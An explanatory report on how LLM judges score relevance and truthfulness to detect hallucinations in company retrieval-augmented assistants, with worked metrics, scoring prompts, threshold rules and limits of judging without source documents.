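# Relevance and truthfulness scores as a test for hallucination in company question answering

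## Relevance, truth and support in company question answering

Many companies use language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write replies to requests, to answer questions from staff and customers. The answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or have no basis in the company's documents. Reading every answer by hand costs too much, so teams ask a second model, the judge, to rate each answer for relevance (does it address the question?) and truthfulness (is it factually correct?). They take a low rating as a sign of hallucination. This assumes that an answer with no basis in the company's documents will also score low on at least one of the two ratings.

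### How a company assistant answers

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant for the nightly hotel limit on business trips. The model behind the assistant was trained on public text, which did not include the company's travel policy. Microsoft's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) and indexes*, a guide for software developers, describes the standard remedy in three steps. The application searches the company's files for passages related to the question. It combines these with the question into a prompt, the text the model receives. The model then writes an answer from the prompt, often with citations.

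The system searches an index by matching keywords or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In a newer variant, agentic retrieval, a model first breaks a complicated question into several narrower searches and runs them in parallel. When the policy changes, the company only has to put the new file in the index and doesn't need to retrain the model.

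The search may return the wrong passages, or only some of the right ones. Even with the right passages in its prompt, the model may write something else. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim et al., 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg, the financial information company, in which 55 people in operations, legal, support and other roles asked a standard RAG assistant about 4,000 questions. Some answers contained plausible links that were not among the pages the search had returned. Others cited a real document that did not contain the text in question. Even when a citation was correct, the reader might have to search a long file for the relevant lines.

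Such errors can spread before anyone corrects them. The support bot for the coding tool Cursor made up a company rule. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that the rule circulated on Hacker News and Reddit before co-founder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy."

Before launch, a team can test its assistant on prepared questions with reference answers that someone has written or verified. Live questions have no reference answers, so LangChain, whose software many developers use for this testing, reserves correctness checks for before release. A team can hardly prepare reference answers for everything staff might ask when the documents keep changing. Even for their test questions, Kabra and colleagues had experts name enough documents to support an answer rather than attempt a complete list.

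A judge can rate live answers without that preparation. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a vendor's guide, suggests that judging 5 to 10 percent of traffic is usually enough to see a trend. Langfuse's system rates answers after they are sent, so reviewers can use the ratings to find bad answers but not to stop them from reaching employees.

### Six answers to one question

An answer is relevant if it addresses what the employee asked, whether or not it is true. *Benchmarking Vector, Graph and Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Pipelines* (2025), a comparison of search methods for telecommunications documents, defines answer relevance as "independent of factual correctness". An answer is true if it agrees with the facts, in this case the limit in force today. Support, also called groundedness or faithfulness, means that the answer follows from the source document,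 which is the company text the assistant should rely on, usually the retrieved passages.

Truth and support are easy to confuse because a claim supported by a good source document is also true. In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024) separate the two by judging factuality against commonly agreed world knowledge and grounding against a collection of documents that the user has chosen. On their account, a claim can have good evidence elsewhere and still be ungrounded because it disagrees with the chosen documents.

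Let the current travel policy set the hotel limit at 180 euros a night, and consider six answers.

| Answer | Relevant? | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 180 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B gives 220 euros, in fluent prose | Yes | No | No |
| C gives 180 euros and adds a true fact found in no document | Yes | Yes | In part |
| D correctly describes the meal allowance in the retrieved policy | No | Yes | Yes |
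| E gives 160 euros, from an outdated policy that the search returned | Yes | No | Yes |
| F states that the documents do not settle the question | Disputed | Only if the passages lack the limit | Only if the passages lack the limit |

Answer B resembles the chatbot's reply in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* summarises. A customer travelling to a grandmother's funeral asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested buying a regular ticket and requesting a partial refund within 90 days, contrary to the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia found for the customer. A relevance score would have done little to catch the error, because the reply addressed the customer's question.

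Whether C passes depends on how strictly a test defines support. Langfuse's guide treats an unsupported claim like a false one because an application limited to its documents cannot verify it. Human annotators in *ragR* (2026), which tests software for assessing RAG answers, similarly judged each statement only by the supplied context, "not general truth", so they would have marked C's extra fact as unsupported. DeepEval, the tool used in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), is more lenient. It counts an answer as faithful if none of its claims contradicts the context, so C would pass. By that rule, answers written without context scored 0.978, higher than every method that retrieved passages (0.893 to 0.902), because there was no context to contradict.

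In answer E, the opposite case, the assistant follows its source and is wrong. For example, the United States government raised its standard lodging rate for travelling federal employees from 110 to 113 dollars for fiscal year 2027 (GSA, *FY 2027 per diem highlights*), starting on 1 October (GovExec, *GSA announces per diem increases for feds this fall*, 2026). An assistant that fetched the previous year's page on 2 October would answer 110 dollars. Because this answer matches the page, someone would have to notice that the page is out of date to find the error.

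Whether answer F is true depends on what the search returned. If the search missed the policy, F is accurate. If the prompt contains the passage with the 180-euro limit, F is false and the source contradicts it, though a reader can't tell this from the wording. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) discusses a real example of the second case, an answer about the cost of adding a floor to a house. There is also no settled view of how relevant F is. *RAGtifier* (2025), a study of RAG systems built for a competition, uses a grading scale that runs from 2 for a correct and relevant answer down to −1 for an incorrect one, with 0 for declining to answer.

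If a hallucination is any statement presented as fact that is false or lacks support, then B, C and E qualify, and so does F when the limit was in the passages. Researchers do not agree on that definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", and by that description E is both faithful and unfaithful. Kabra and colleagues count a hallucination only when an answer cites a page that the search did not return, so B would not count if it cited the right policy. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

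### Two meanings of "reference-free"

Vendors and researchers describe many judges as reference-free, and they use the term in two senses.

In one sense, "reference-free" means only that nobody has supplied a correct answer. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, reserve "reference" for a text that can count as correct, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. They call everything else the evaluator receives, apart from the answer itself, "context", which for question answering includes background knowledge. A judge that reads the whole travel policy before rating answer B is therefore reference-free in this sense. So is Langfuse's ready-made hallucination judge, which compares the answer with the question and the recorded passages. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its list of predefined judges. The groundedness judge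 takes the question, the answer and the context and requires no "ground truth", while the correctness judge requires a list of expected facts.

In the other sense of "reference-free", the judge has no source document either. Müller and colleagues call checks against evidence "reference-based" and use "reference-free" only for methods that consult no evidence. The reference-free baseline in *SAGE* (2025), a study of evaluation with web search, is a judge that does not search. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) prints the prompt for such a "blind judge", which receives only the question and the answer. The prompt directs the judge to look for suspiciously specific details, conflict with widely known facts, false confidence and internal inconsistency. Answer B may show none of these, and its 220 euros is no more specific than the correct 180.

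The senses of "reference-free" can be confused even within one company's documentation. Langfuse's *Evaluation* describes a reference-free evaluator as assessing the output "on its own", with tone of voice as an example, although the firm's hallucination judge compares the output with recorded passages. A working system can also switch between the senses by accident. Langfuse's judges of live traffic receive only the data attached to the step they are rating, so if a developer has not recorded the retrieved passages there, a judge meant to use the source runs without it.

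Readers therefore need to know what the judge received. Kumar and colleagues observe that general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a reference answer, whereas grounding checks, which test whether the source supports an answer, also use the retrieved passages. A judge without the source can't compare the answer's 220 with the source's 180, so it has to assess from its own knowledge whether 220 is right.

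### Why company facts are hard to judge

A judge's knowledge is most limited on the subjects that company assistants mostly handle. Internal policies are private, so a judge trained on public text probably had none of them in its training data. Kabra and colleagues say their company's data falls outside what most semantic models were trained on, and give this as one reason for checking passages by literal word overlap instead of by meaning. Policies also change, so a judge that learned the American lodging rate from last year's web pages would mark the new, correct figure as wrong.

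Hotel limits vary widely, so knowing what is normal elsewhere does not settle the matter either. The European Union sets ceilings by country for its own staff, which the European Commission reviewed in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/693* (2025). A table on euemployment.eu puts them at 109 euros for Romania, 154 for Spain and 198 for Sweden. The American government sets rates above its standard one for 295 areas. Both 180 and 220 are therefore ordinary, and a judge with excellent general knowledge of travel policies would still have no reason to prefer one to the other.

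General knowledge can mislead even a judge that has been given the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four public datasets, replaced the reference answer with a different one, and asked thirteen judge models whether candidate answers matched the reference supplied. The task needs no knowledge of the subject. Yet on a set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. The judges often rejected candidates that agreed with the replacement. GPT-5, a later model, fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

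Random replacements may be absurd, unlike a company's hotel limit, so the study's plausible replacements are closer to the company case. With those, GPT-4o fell less, from 99.1 to 77.1 percent on the same subject. Studies differ somewhat on whether newer models still have the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading answers, and warns that the bias may grow in stronger models, but it infers this for GPT-5.2 from that model's behaviour on other tasks. Lee and colleagues tested grading itself, so their GPT-5 result is better evidence. However, their judges were given a correct answer, and a judge without the source has nothing to check its own expectations against.

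### Measuring how well a judge detects errors

Studies of judges report a few standard measures. In a hypothetical example, a company collects 100 answers to the hotel question. Human reviewers rate 80 of them good and 20 bad because those 20 give 220 euros, as answer B does. The judge flags 15 of the bad answers and 8 of the good ones.

Recall is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags, 8 of 80, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, 15 of 23, or 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, or 0.825. Flagging at random would give 0.5.

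Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge and the reviewers agree on 87 of the 100 answers. Given how often each calls an answer bad, they would agree on about 66 by chance. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), which is about 0.62 before rounding the inputs.

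Some of these figures depend heavily on how common bad answers are. Suppose the same judge, with the same recall and false alarm rate, checks 1,000 answers of which only 20 are bad. It still catches 15 of them but now raises 98 false alarms.

| Measure | 20 bad answers in 100 | 20 bad answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.825 | 0.825 |
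| Precision | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.20 |

A reviewer in the second company would open about seven or eight flagged answers for every real error. Accuracy alone would not show this, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time.

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, and the measures above then depend on the cut-off a team picks. AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the judge ranks a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one, and chance is again 0.5. For example, if two good answers receive truthfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two bad ones receive 0.7 and 0.3, the bad answer scores lower in three of the four good-bad pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

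All of these measures also depend on which answers the reviewers count as bad. If the reviewers check for support as well as truth, they also count answers like C as bad, and a judge that passes those answers has lower recall, even though its verdicts are the same.

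## How relevance and truthfulness scores are computed

A relevance score usually comes from one of two procedures. In the first, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and a program compares them with the employee's question. In the second, a judge reads the question and the answer and gives a rating. Truthfulness scores also come mostly from a judge's direct rating. A rule then determines whether the scores trigger an alarm, and under some rules an answer can pass even though the judge rated it as false.

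### Relevance by generated questions

The method of generated questions comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a paper on software of the same name for testing RAG systems. A model receives the answer without the question and writes n questions that the answer would fit. The prompt is one line: "Generate a question for the given answer." An embedding model then computes an embedding for each generated question and for the real one. The relevance score (AR) is the average similarity between the real question q and the generated questions q₁ to qₙ:

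AR = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, the program multiplies their corresponding numbers, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of their lengths. For example, if the embeddings are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

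The reasoning, according to the software's documentation (Ragas' *Response Relevancy*), is that if an answer addresses a question, one can probably reconstruct the question from the answer alone. For example, if someone asks where France is and what its capital is, "France is in western Europe" is a low-relevance answer because the questions reconstructed from it would all be about location, not the capital.

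The default is three generated questions. In the hotel example, the real question is "What is the nightly hotel limit on business trips?" Answer B gives 220 euros, which is false, and answer D correctly describes the meal allowance. With invented similarities, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Generated question | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|---|
| B | What is the nightly hotel limit for business trips? | 0.97 |
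| B | How much can staff spend on a hotel per night? | 0.90 |
| B | What is the maximum hotel rate when travelling for work? | 0.92 |
| D | What is the daily meal allowance on business trips? | 0.71 |
| D | How much can staff spend on food when travelling? | 0.63 |
| D | What does the travel policy pay for meals? | 0.61 |

B scores (0.97 + 0.90 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.93, and D scores (0.71 + 0.63 + 0.61) / 3 = 0.65. The lower score correctly identifies D as the answer that misses the question. But if we change the 220 in B to the correct 180, the model will probably write the same three questions, and the score will still be 0.93. Es and colleagues intended this, since they define answer relevance so that it "does not take into account factuality" and penalises only incomplete or redundant answers. Their system has a separate faithfulness score, for which a judge checks the answer against the retrieved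 passages for unsupported claims.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In the documentation's example, a direct and correct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917 rather than 1. Two questions about travel expenses resemble each other whatever the answers contain, so D's 0.65 does not mean that D is 65 percent relevant. The similarities also depend on the embedding model. The paper used a model from OpenAI and the documentation's example uses a later one, so a cut-off that works with one may not suit the other.

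Evasive answers need a special rule. "I don't know whether Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" contains the whole question, so a model can reconstruct it almost word for word and the similarity will be high. The 2023 paper has no rule for this and the documentation page doesn't mention one, but the code includes one. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* ("Understanding the RAGAS prompts", 2025), a Japanese programmer's guide to version 0.3, explains it using the Mount Fuji example. Each time the model writes a question, it must also mark whether the answer is noncommittal, meaning evasive, vague or ambiguous. If it marks the answer noncommittal every time, the program sets the score to 0. Otherwise, the score remains the average similarity.

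Answer F, which says the documents do not settle the hotel question, could therefore get 0 or about 0.9, depending on a single mark out of three. The guide's author suspects that one decision per answer would be more stable. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a separate implementation of the same score, keeps the rule that all marks must agree. If F gets 0, a team that treats low relevance as a sign of hallucination would get an alarm for F, even when the search missed the policy and F is accurate, but no alarm for B.

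### Relevance by direct rating

For a direct rating, the judge's prompt contains a definition of relevance, a scale, the question, the answer and a format for the verdict. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* gives a short example with a true-or-false verdict. An answer fails if it addresses a related but different question or only part of the question. Style, length and factual correctness don't count. B passes this test and D fails.

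Refusals also fail on relevance, even when the model was right to refuse. Langfuse reasons that if refusals passed, a model could become more cautious without its relevance score changing. Its judge records refusals as a second score, which a team could use to stop answers like F from triggering a hallucination alarm.

Graded scales differ in what they measure. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the prompts AWS uses when that model is the judge. Its five-level relevance scale measures how much of the answer is relevant, from no part to every part, and not how much of the question the answer covers. If an employee asks for the hotel limit and the meal allowance, an answer that gives only the meal allowance could get the top score because every part of it is relevant. AWS has a separate completeness score for the missing half and another score for refusals.

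Microsoft's evaluation library for the .NET software platform contains two relevance prompts, only one of which takes accuracy into account. Under *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs*, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how much of the response relates to the request, "regardless of truth of statements". Under *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, an off-topic response gets 1, an incorrect one 2, an incomplete one 3, a complete one 4, and a complete one with useful additions 5.

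A low score from the second prompt could be a sign of a false answer, but the judge receives only the question and the response. The prompt's definition of an incorrect response refers to "the provided information", but no such information is included. One of the prompt's examples of an incorrect response is that two firms completed their merger on April 10th. The prompt doesn't give the right date, so a judge could call the answer wrong only if it already knew about the merger. A judge that reads answer B would also have to rely on what it already knew.

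The approach works better on public facts. Microsoft's Azure documentation, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, defines relevance similarly. In its example, the question is whether Marie Curie was born in Paris, and the response is no, in Warsaw. The judge gives the response 4 out of 5, with the explanation that it is correct, although the judge was given nothing to check Curie's birthplace against.

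The same word thus covers quite different tests:

| Method | Scale | Answer to half the question | Refusal | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, version 0.3 | Usually 0 to 1 | Lower similarity | 0 if all marks agree | Not counted |
| Langfuse | Pass or fail | Fails | Fails; separate refusal score | Not counted |
| AWS | 0 to 4 | Can score 4 | No rule; separate refusal score | No rule |
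| *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs* | 1 to 5 | Can score 5 | No rule | Not counted |
| *RelevanceEvaluator.cs* | 1 to 5 | 3 | No rule | 2 |

Langfuse recommends pass or fail over a scale of 1 to 5. It argues that a binary verdict forces a team to define what is acceptable, while the difference between a 3 and a 4 stays undefined, so scores change over time and differ between evaluators. Databricks' *Answer and context relevance judges* also return yes or no. Langfuse's objection is weaker when the levels of a scale have definitions and examples, as in the merger prompt. A graded score also lets a team change its cut-off later without judging every answer again.

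### Truthfulness by direct rating

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, introduced an early and influential model for judging truth. The paper tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. To avoid having people read every answer, the researchers further trained a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, on questions and answers labeled true or false. From a new question and answer, without a reference answer, this model predicted whether a person would call the answer true. Its predictions matched human verdicts in 90 to 96 percent of cases.

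That result is weak evidence of how well a judge would score a company assistant's answers. The judge's training examples covered every question in the test, so only the answers were new. A general-purpose judge has had no such training on a company's travel policy.

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a second judge to score informativeness. They count "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truth score by never answering. They therefore report the share of answers that are both true and informative. A relevance score serves a similar purpose in company systems, where a truth score alone would reward an assistant for answering the hotel question with a correct remark about meals.

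Current judges mostly rely on instructions instead of special training. In *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs*, the judge reads the chat history, the question and the response and rates "how true are the verifiable statements in the response", regardless of their relevance. A rating of 1 means the response is totally false, 3 means it is somewhat true, and 5 means it is completely true. A longer version of the prompt also requires a short explanation and a category for any rating below 5. The categories are incorrect information, outdated information, information that is misleading given what the user wants, and "other".

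Unless the chat history includes the source document, this judge, too, can rely only on its training. The prompt's examples come from programming, where that training is likely to cover the facts. One is a false claim about the speed of quicksort, a standard sorting method, and another is an outdated instruction for installing Python 2. To classify answer E's 160 euros as outdated information, the judge would need evidence that the company had changed its policy.

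The scale also has no named category for claims that the judge can't check. Its levels measure how much of a response is true, so a judge that can't tell whether 220 euros is right has no suitable rating for B, which makes a single claim. It could choose 3, but 3 means that the response is somewhat true. It could instead decide that a private company's limit is not a "verifiable" statement, but then it would have nothing to rate.

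The scale also gives less weight to an error in a longer answer. If an assistant states the false limit along with nine true sentences about receipts and booking, most of the response is true and the right rating is 4, even though the employee would still book the wrong hotel.

AWS has a three-level correctness score (incorrect, partially correct or correct) for use without a reference answer. Its prompt wrongly tells the judge to expect a reference response and says that a correct answer should have the same meaning. The template supplies only the question and the candidate answer, so the judge must rely on its training or on the text of the question. If a team has put the retrieved passages into the assistant's prompt, the template passes them on, and the judge does have the source.

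A truthfulness prompt with a reference answer can look similar but serve a different purpose. In *Evaluating truthfulness*, Leal and Frenchi had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 ("not truthful") to 5 ("completely truthful") against a "gold standard" answer about the three eras of the Phanerozoic, the current geological eon. They altered an answer in 21 ways and wrote down the score each version should get. GPT-4 gave the expected score 16 times, a lower one four times and a higher one once.

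A score from GPT-4 may not match its definition on the scale. GPT-4 gave 2 to an answer with two correct eras and one wrong one, although its written explanation called the answer "moderately truthful", which should have meant a 3. The graded scale did have one advantage over a yes-or-no prompt. The unfinished sentence "The three eras of the Phanerozoic eon are" was rated truthful under the yes-or-no prompt but got 2 on the scale, though Leal and Frenchi thought it deserved 1.

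### From scores to an alarm

Teams set a threshold and flag every answer that scores below it. Microsoft's Azure documentation gives a default relevance threshold of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of exactly 3 passes. If the levels mean the same as in the .NET prompt with the merger example, incorrect answers fail and incomplete ones pass. NeuralTrust, another vendor, also has a default of 3, but its relevance scale ends at 3, so only the top score passes. Teams therefore need to check the scale before copying a threshold from one tool to another.

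The long answer with nine true sentences would pass a truthfulness threshold of 3, because its correct rating is 4. A threshold of 5 would flag it, but it would also flag every good answer that the judge happened to rate 4.

A team can set a threshold for each score or combine the two. Suppose it rates relevance and truthfulness from 1 to 5, combines the ratings by taking either their average or their minimum, and flags combined scores below 3. The ratings here are invented. For B, the judge rates 220 euros as mostly false in one case and finds the figure plausible in the other.

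| Answer | Relevance | Truthfulness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct limit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, rated mostly false | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B, rated mostly true | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| D, correct but about meals | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| F, documents do not settle it | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The average flags nothing. In the first case for B, the judge caught the error, but the relevance of 5 raises the combined score to 3.5. With this threshold, no fully relevant answer can be flagged, because even one that the judge rates as totally false averages (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, which passes. Most invented company rules are fully relevant, since an assistant makes them up to answer the question.

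Raising the threshold to 4 would flag the first B. It would also flag an answer that scores 4 for relevance and 3 for truthfulness, which has the same average of 3.5 but would pass the minimum rule with a threshold of 3. The same average can result from a slight weakness in both scores or a serious failure in one.

The minimum flags the first B because one low score is enough. The "true and informative" measure in *TruthfulQA* also requires an answer to pass both tests. However, the minimum also flags every refusal and every off-topic answer, so D and F are among the suspected hallucinations. Langfuse advises against blended scores because they hide which kind of failure has occurred. With separate thresholds, a reviewer would see that D and F had failed on relevance and B on truthfulness.

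No rule helps in the second case for B, because the judge has rated the false limit as mostly true and both scores are high. Any threshold that flagged these scores would also flag many good answers.

### Unstable and crowded scores

A threshold works best if the judge gives an answer the same score each time and scores bad answers clearly lower than good ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions on twelve judge models, including three that had been trained specifically for judging. The judges saw an instruction and one response, with no reference answer, and rated the response's overall quality. Truthfulness and the avoidance of hallucinations were among several criteria, so the results apply only indirectly to a separate truthfulness score.

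The researchers drew 5,000 prompts from a public dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Each judge rated every response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score in only 70 to 80 percent of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50 percent.

Suppose a judge rates the truthfulness of answer B as 2 in seven out of ten runs and 3 in the rest. If the alarm goes off for ratings below 3, it goes off in seven of the ten runs, so whether a reviewer sees B depends partly on chance.

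Much of this variation is avoidable. It arises because a model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Girrbach and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which removes the variation they measured. Langfuse's script and *RelevanceEvaluator.cs* both use zero. The judge then gives the same score each time, even if that score is wrong.

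Leal and Frenchi also repeated their test 30 times, and GPT-4 gave 19 of the 21 answers the same truthfulness score in every run. The reference answer may have made the scores more consistent, but they also used a different judge and only one question, and do not report the temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero does not stop scores from crowding near the top of the scale. In the test by Girrbach and colleagues, which used a scale of 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges also gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute this to most responses looking good when there is nothing to compare them with. A threshold in the middle of the scale would flag very few answers, so a team would have to set it near the top, where a difference of one point decides whether an answer passes.

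Scores that crowd together also produce ties. On the scale of 1 to 5, the judge based on Meta's Llama 70B model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5 percent. InternLM2.5 had the most ties of any judge, at 69 percent. GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people.

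Lengthening the scale to ten levels helped only partly. Llama's ties fell to 27.1 percent of pairs, but the share of pairs in which it scored the rejected response higher rose from 7.4 to 11.7 percent. The ten-level prompt printed in the paper still contains the instruction to write a number between 1 and 5, which may have confused some models. All twelve judges are models that anyone can download, and none has many more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best commercial judges of 2026 may well be more consistent.

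Girrbach and colleagues also tried to get finer scores from the same judges. Before a judge model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and they averaged the numbers weighted by these probabilities. If a judge gives a 20 percent probability to 3, 50 percent to 4 and 30 percent to 5, the score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. These scores do not vary between runs and rarely tie.

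On ten sets of paired responses, this raised Llama's average accuracy at picking the better response from 0.76 to 0.80, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, from 0.74 to 0.64. For single responses, Llama's weighted scores matched ratings by people or GPT-4 about as well as its plain ratings from 1 to 10 did, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.61. A company monitor scores single responses, since it has only one answer to each question.

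## What a judge can infer without the source document

Steadier scores and better thresholds help only if the judge's input contains something that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. When the answers are about a company's private rules, the input often contains no such information.

### Two companies, one answer

Suppose employees at two companies ask the same assistant for their company's nightly hotel limit, and both get the answer "220 euros". The first company's policy sets the limit at 220 euros, and the second's sets it at 180. A judge that sees only the question and the answer receives the same text in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. That verdict will either miss the error at the second company or raise a false alarm at the first.

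A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run does no better on average. If it flags this answer in 30 percent of runs, it is right 70 percent of the time at the first company and 30 percent at the second, which averages 50 percent. Any other flagging rate gives the same average.

Kumar and colleagues make this argument about their house-extension example, where the verdict depends on whether the retrieved passages include a price. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of AI agents, proves a general version. If two cases differ only in a detail that an earlier step removed, any checker that works only from what is left gives both the same score.

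Real cases are rarely split evenly. Let x be everything the judge has to go on, and let P(correct | x) be the share of correct answers among all the cases that would look the same to it. A judge that passes x with probability r is right with probability r × P(correct | x) + (1 − r) × (1 − P(correct | x)). This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one. Over all inputs, therefore:

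highest possible accuracy = average over x of max(P(correct | x), 1 − P(correct | x))

Suppose 1,000 answers include 900 that look ordinary, 27 of them wrong, and 100 that look odd, 30 of them wrong. If the judge can't distinguish the answers in any other way, its accuracy can't exceed 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.943. It achieves this maximum by passing every answer, because most of the odd-looking answers are also right.

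Balanced accuracy is more informative here. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper, uses a textbook result that the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + d), where d is the total variation distance, a measure of how differently good and bad answers are distributed over the possible inputs. With only two kinds of input, odd-looking and normal-looking answers, d is the difference between the share of bad answers that look odd and the share of good answers that do. Those shares are 53 percent (30 of 57) and 7 percent (70 of 943), so d is about 0.45 and the best balanced accuracy is about 0.73. If good and bad answers look odd equally often, d is 0, and both balanced accuracy and AUROC stay at chance.

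Further processing can't increase d. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the principle that once a step has lost a distinction, no later step can restore it from what remains. A longer prompt, step-by-step reasoning or a larger model may help a judge use the signs it has, and many judges probably perform well below their limit. But the judge still can't use these methods to determine which of the two companies it is dealing with. A judge that searches the company's files can exceed the limit because it has a new input.

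### Errors that show in the answer

The two-company argument is weaker for public facts such as Marie Curie's birthplace, which a judge may have learned in training. In the formula, the information a judge learned in training is part of x. Kumar and colleagues call it a second channel of information, though a partial and unreliable one.

A judge can spot some errors without knowing the subject. An answer that gives the nightly limit as 180 euros in its first sentence and 220 in its last must be wrong somewhere, whatever the actual limit is. A limit of 2,000 euros a night is possible but unlikely enough to flag.

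Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested how well judges detect different kinds of false claim. Their three judges were small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and they saw only the claim, without a question or any evidence. The claims came from public fact-checking datasets, and the panel accepted a claim if at least two judges did. Restated in the measures used here, the results were:

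| Type of false claim | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Conflicts with common sense | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Names the wrong person, place or thing | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Conflicts with scientific findings | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Gives an altered year, count or quantity | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The judges caught nearly all the self-contradictions but performed close to chance on altered numbers. An answer with 220 in place of 180 belongs in the last row. The numbers in this test were also public facts, which the judges may have read.

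Adding judges gave little protection. All three accepted 20 percent of the altered numbers. Among the altered numbers that GPT-4o identified as false, the three judges were all wrong about three times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A panel of larger models, two of them with about 70 billion parameters, accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 40 for the small models. The larger models may also have accepted more of the true claims, so this difference doesn't show that they are worse judges.

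Stronger models do better on some public facts. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to spot fabricated citations from the bibliographic entry alone. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the real citations. Most models found nearly every entry with a crude defect, such as placeholder authors or a nonexistent venue. They had more trouble with swapped authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, because spotting these requires exact knowledge.

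### Why private facts are the worst case

In the same study, GPT-5.1 tended to treat papers as fabricated when it lacked that knowledge. Its false alarm rate rose from 41 to 76 percent on a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had more recent training data, stayed at 7 and 12 percent. Kim and colleagues could not establish whether these two had seen the papers or were better at not flagging unfamiliar ones.

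Newer training data will not solve the problem for an unpublished travel policy. The judge may flag unfamiliar claims or pass reasonable-sounding ones. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, rewording the prompt alone moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls a fact "arbitrary" if a model can't determine its truth from the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by giving each question one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. Birthdays are the main example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help with the next person's.

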